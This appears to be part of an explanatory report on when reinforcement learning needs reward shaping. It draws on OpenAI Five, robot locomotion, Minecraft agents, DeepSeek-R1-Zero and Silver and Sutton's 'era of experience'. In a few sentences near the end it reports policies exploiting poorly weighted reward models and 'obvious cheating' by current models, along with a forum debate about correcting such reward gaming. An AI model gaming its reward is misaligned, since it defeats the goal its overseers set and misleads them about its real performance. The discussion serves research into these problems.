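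Training on wins and losses alone could start because self-play gives even a beginner an opponent it can beat. The difficulty is assigning credit, since a single win or loss is the only feedback on thousands of actions. OpenAI concluded that existing algorithms could handle such long games if they ran at sufficient scale and had a reasonable way of exploring.

In robotics, varied surroundings can partly replace a detailed reward. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies on many kinds of terrain, using deliberately simple, generic rewards. The bodies learned to jump, crouch and turn, skills that are hard to write a sensible reward for. Heess and colleagues suggest that an environment that looks more complex may make learning easier, though they don't claim that variety is always enough.

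Rewards for real robots are usually more elaborate. *Learning Agile Locomotion on Risky Terrains* (2023) describes a legged robot that crosses stepping stones and balance beams. The robot is rewarded for reaching the right position and heading, and penalised for collisions, fast joint movements and sudden acceleration. Many of these terms aren't shaping in the strict sense, because protecting the robot from damage is part of the goal. The same reward function worked on every terrain in simulation, but it needed small changes for particular terrains to produce good movement in the real world. Environment design can also go wrong. When trained on an unsuitable sequence of terrains, the robot learned a crawling motion that couldn't get it across a balance beam, even one far easier than real terrain.

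Two systems that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building, were rewarded for milestones along the way, not only for the final item. Finding a diamond requires making a long series of tools, from a wooden pickaxe to an iron one. OpenAI's VPT (2022) first learned from about 70,000 hours of online video and then received rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, while the same reinforcement learning without the video training received almost no reward. DreamerV3 (2023) found diamonds without any human examples. It received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in a game, ending with the diamond.

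Language models have needed much less reward design on mathematics. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 model, with rewards only for a correct answer and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem. Zhu and colleagues' software-repair agents likewise learned from whether the repaired program passed its tests. For longer office-style tasks, *Tev* returned to a form of shaping.

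| System | Reward during training | What made early progress possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, full version | 21 weighted terms | Shaped rewards and equal opponents |
| OpenAI Five, small test | Win or loss | Equal opponents |
| VPT | Each item towards a diamond pickaxe | Videos of people playing |
| DreamerV3 | 12 milestones | The early milestones |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Correct answer and format | Pretraining, with 15.6% success at the start |
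| Yuksekgonul and colleagues' graphics-processor code | Inverse of running time | A slow working program supplied at the start |

The systems differ in too many ways for the number of reward terms to measure difficulty. But each system that used no shaping had some other source of early successes.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton had argued in 2019 that the biggest advances come from large amounts of computation and little built-in human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

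They first argue that systems in mathematics, programming and science have used or will soon use up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that human data doesn't contain discoveries people haven't made yet. Their example is AlphaProof, a formal mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

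When an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its results, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore want *grounded rewards*, which measure what happened after the action. An AI teaching assistant could learn from exam results, and an AI materials scientist from the measured strength of a new material. People can provide grounded rewards too, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it rather than judging the recipe.

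A single measurement rarely captures what a user wants, so one proposal is to have a neural network select and combine signals for each goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct the network over time, and a small amount of this feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

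This proposal reduces the work of designing rewards by hand but doesn't remove the design problem. The network still has to weight steps against hours of sleep, and a policy can exploit a poor weighting just as policies exploited the reward models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. User feedback may reveal the mistake, but only after the policy has acted on it. Grounded rewards can also be as sparse as a win in Dota 2. An exam score after six months of lessons gives little evidence of which lesson helped. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn to predict the effects of its actions, including future rewards, and plan with those predictions instead of waiting for each result.

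The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that systems need contact with the world, but objects that experience is broader than reward and that people learn much from others through language. Hübotter and colleagues' results support this objection, because their model learned more from error messages and its own successes than a model trained with GRPO did from scores alone. But their method still depends on experience, because the messages describe what happened when the model's own programs ran. The evidence therefore favours wider use of experience more than a return to imitation.

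The forum post *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* raises a different criticism, about the goals such systems would develop. The discussion beneath it is about whether developers can keep correcting the reward. The post's author expects ordinary debugging to deal with obvious cheating in current models, but is concerned with future systems whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. One commenter doubts that such corrections are enough, because they may work in every case developers test and then fail in a more extreme one. Neither view is based on an experiment with the kind of system Silver and Sutton describe.

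### What decides whether shaping is needed

How much reward shaping is needed depends mostly on the chance of a first success. If a rollout succeeds with probability p and training allows for N rollouts, the run will contain about Np successes at the starting rate. R1-Zero's starting model solved about one AIME problem in six, so an outcome reward was enough. When Np is far below one, training needs something besides the outcome reward, and a designed reward is only one option.

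Longer tasks fail more often because the risk of error at each step compounds. The next table shows how often a policy completes tasks of different lengths if it gets each step right 80% of the time.

| Steps | One try per step | Three tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% | 45% |
| 500 | practically zero | 1.8% |

A policy can succeed often enough to learn from even a 500-step task if error messages are reliable and mistakes are reversible. Without those conditions, a policy that is right 80% of the time at each step will almost never complete a 100-step task. Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which actions led to success, even after the policy has first succeeded. This was the case in the Dota 2 experiment that rewarded only wins, where shaping made learning much faster but wasn't needed to start it.

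The remaining factor is how finely the environment distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. If it returns only "fail", even a thousand failed rollouts don't show the policy how to improve. A capable language model can begin to improve before any rollout succeeds if the environment also returns the input that crashed the program. Scores such as a running time or a mathematical bound can rank almost every pair of valid attempts. Such a score helps only if it tracks the real goal and the policy can reach better scores from its current behaviour.

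Some tasks combine rare successes, many steps and an environment that gives no feedback until the end. Shaping would be most valuable for these tasks, but it requires someone who knows what progress looks like. Progress is easy to describe when a robot is opening a drawer, but describing it for an open mathematical problem with no graded score may be almost as hard as solving the problem. Developers are then left with easier related problems, partial solutions or many more attempts.
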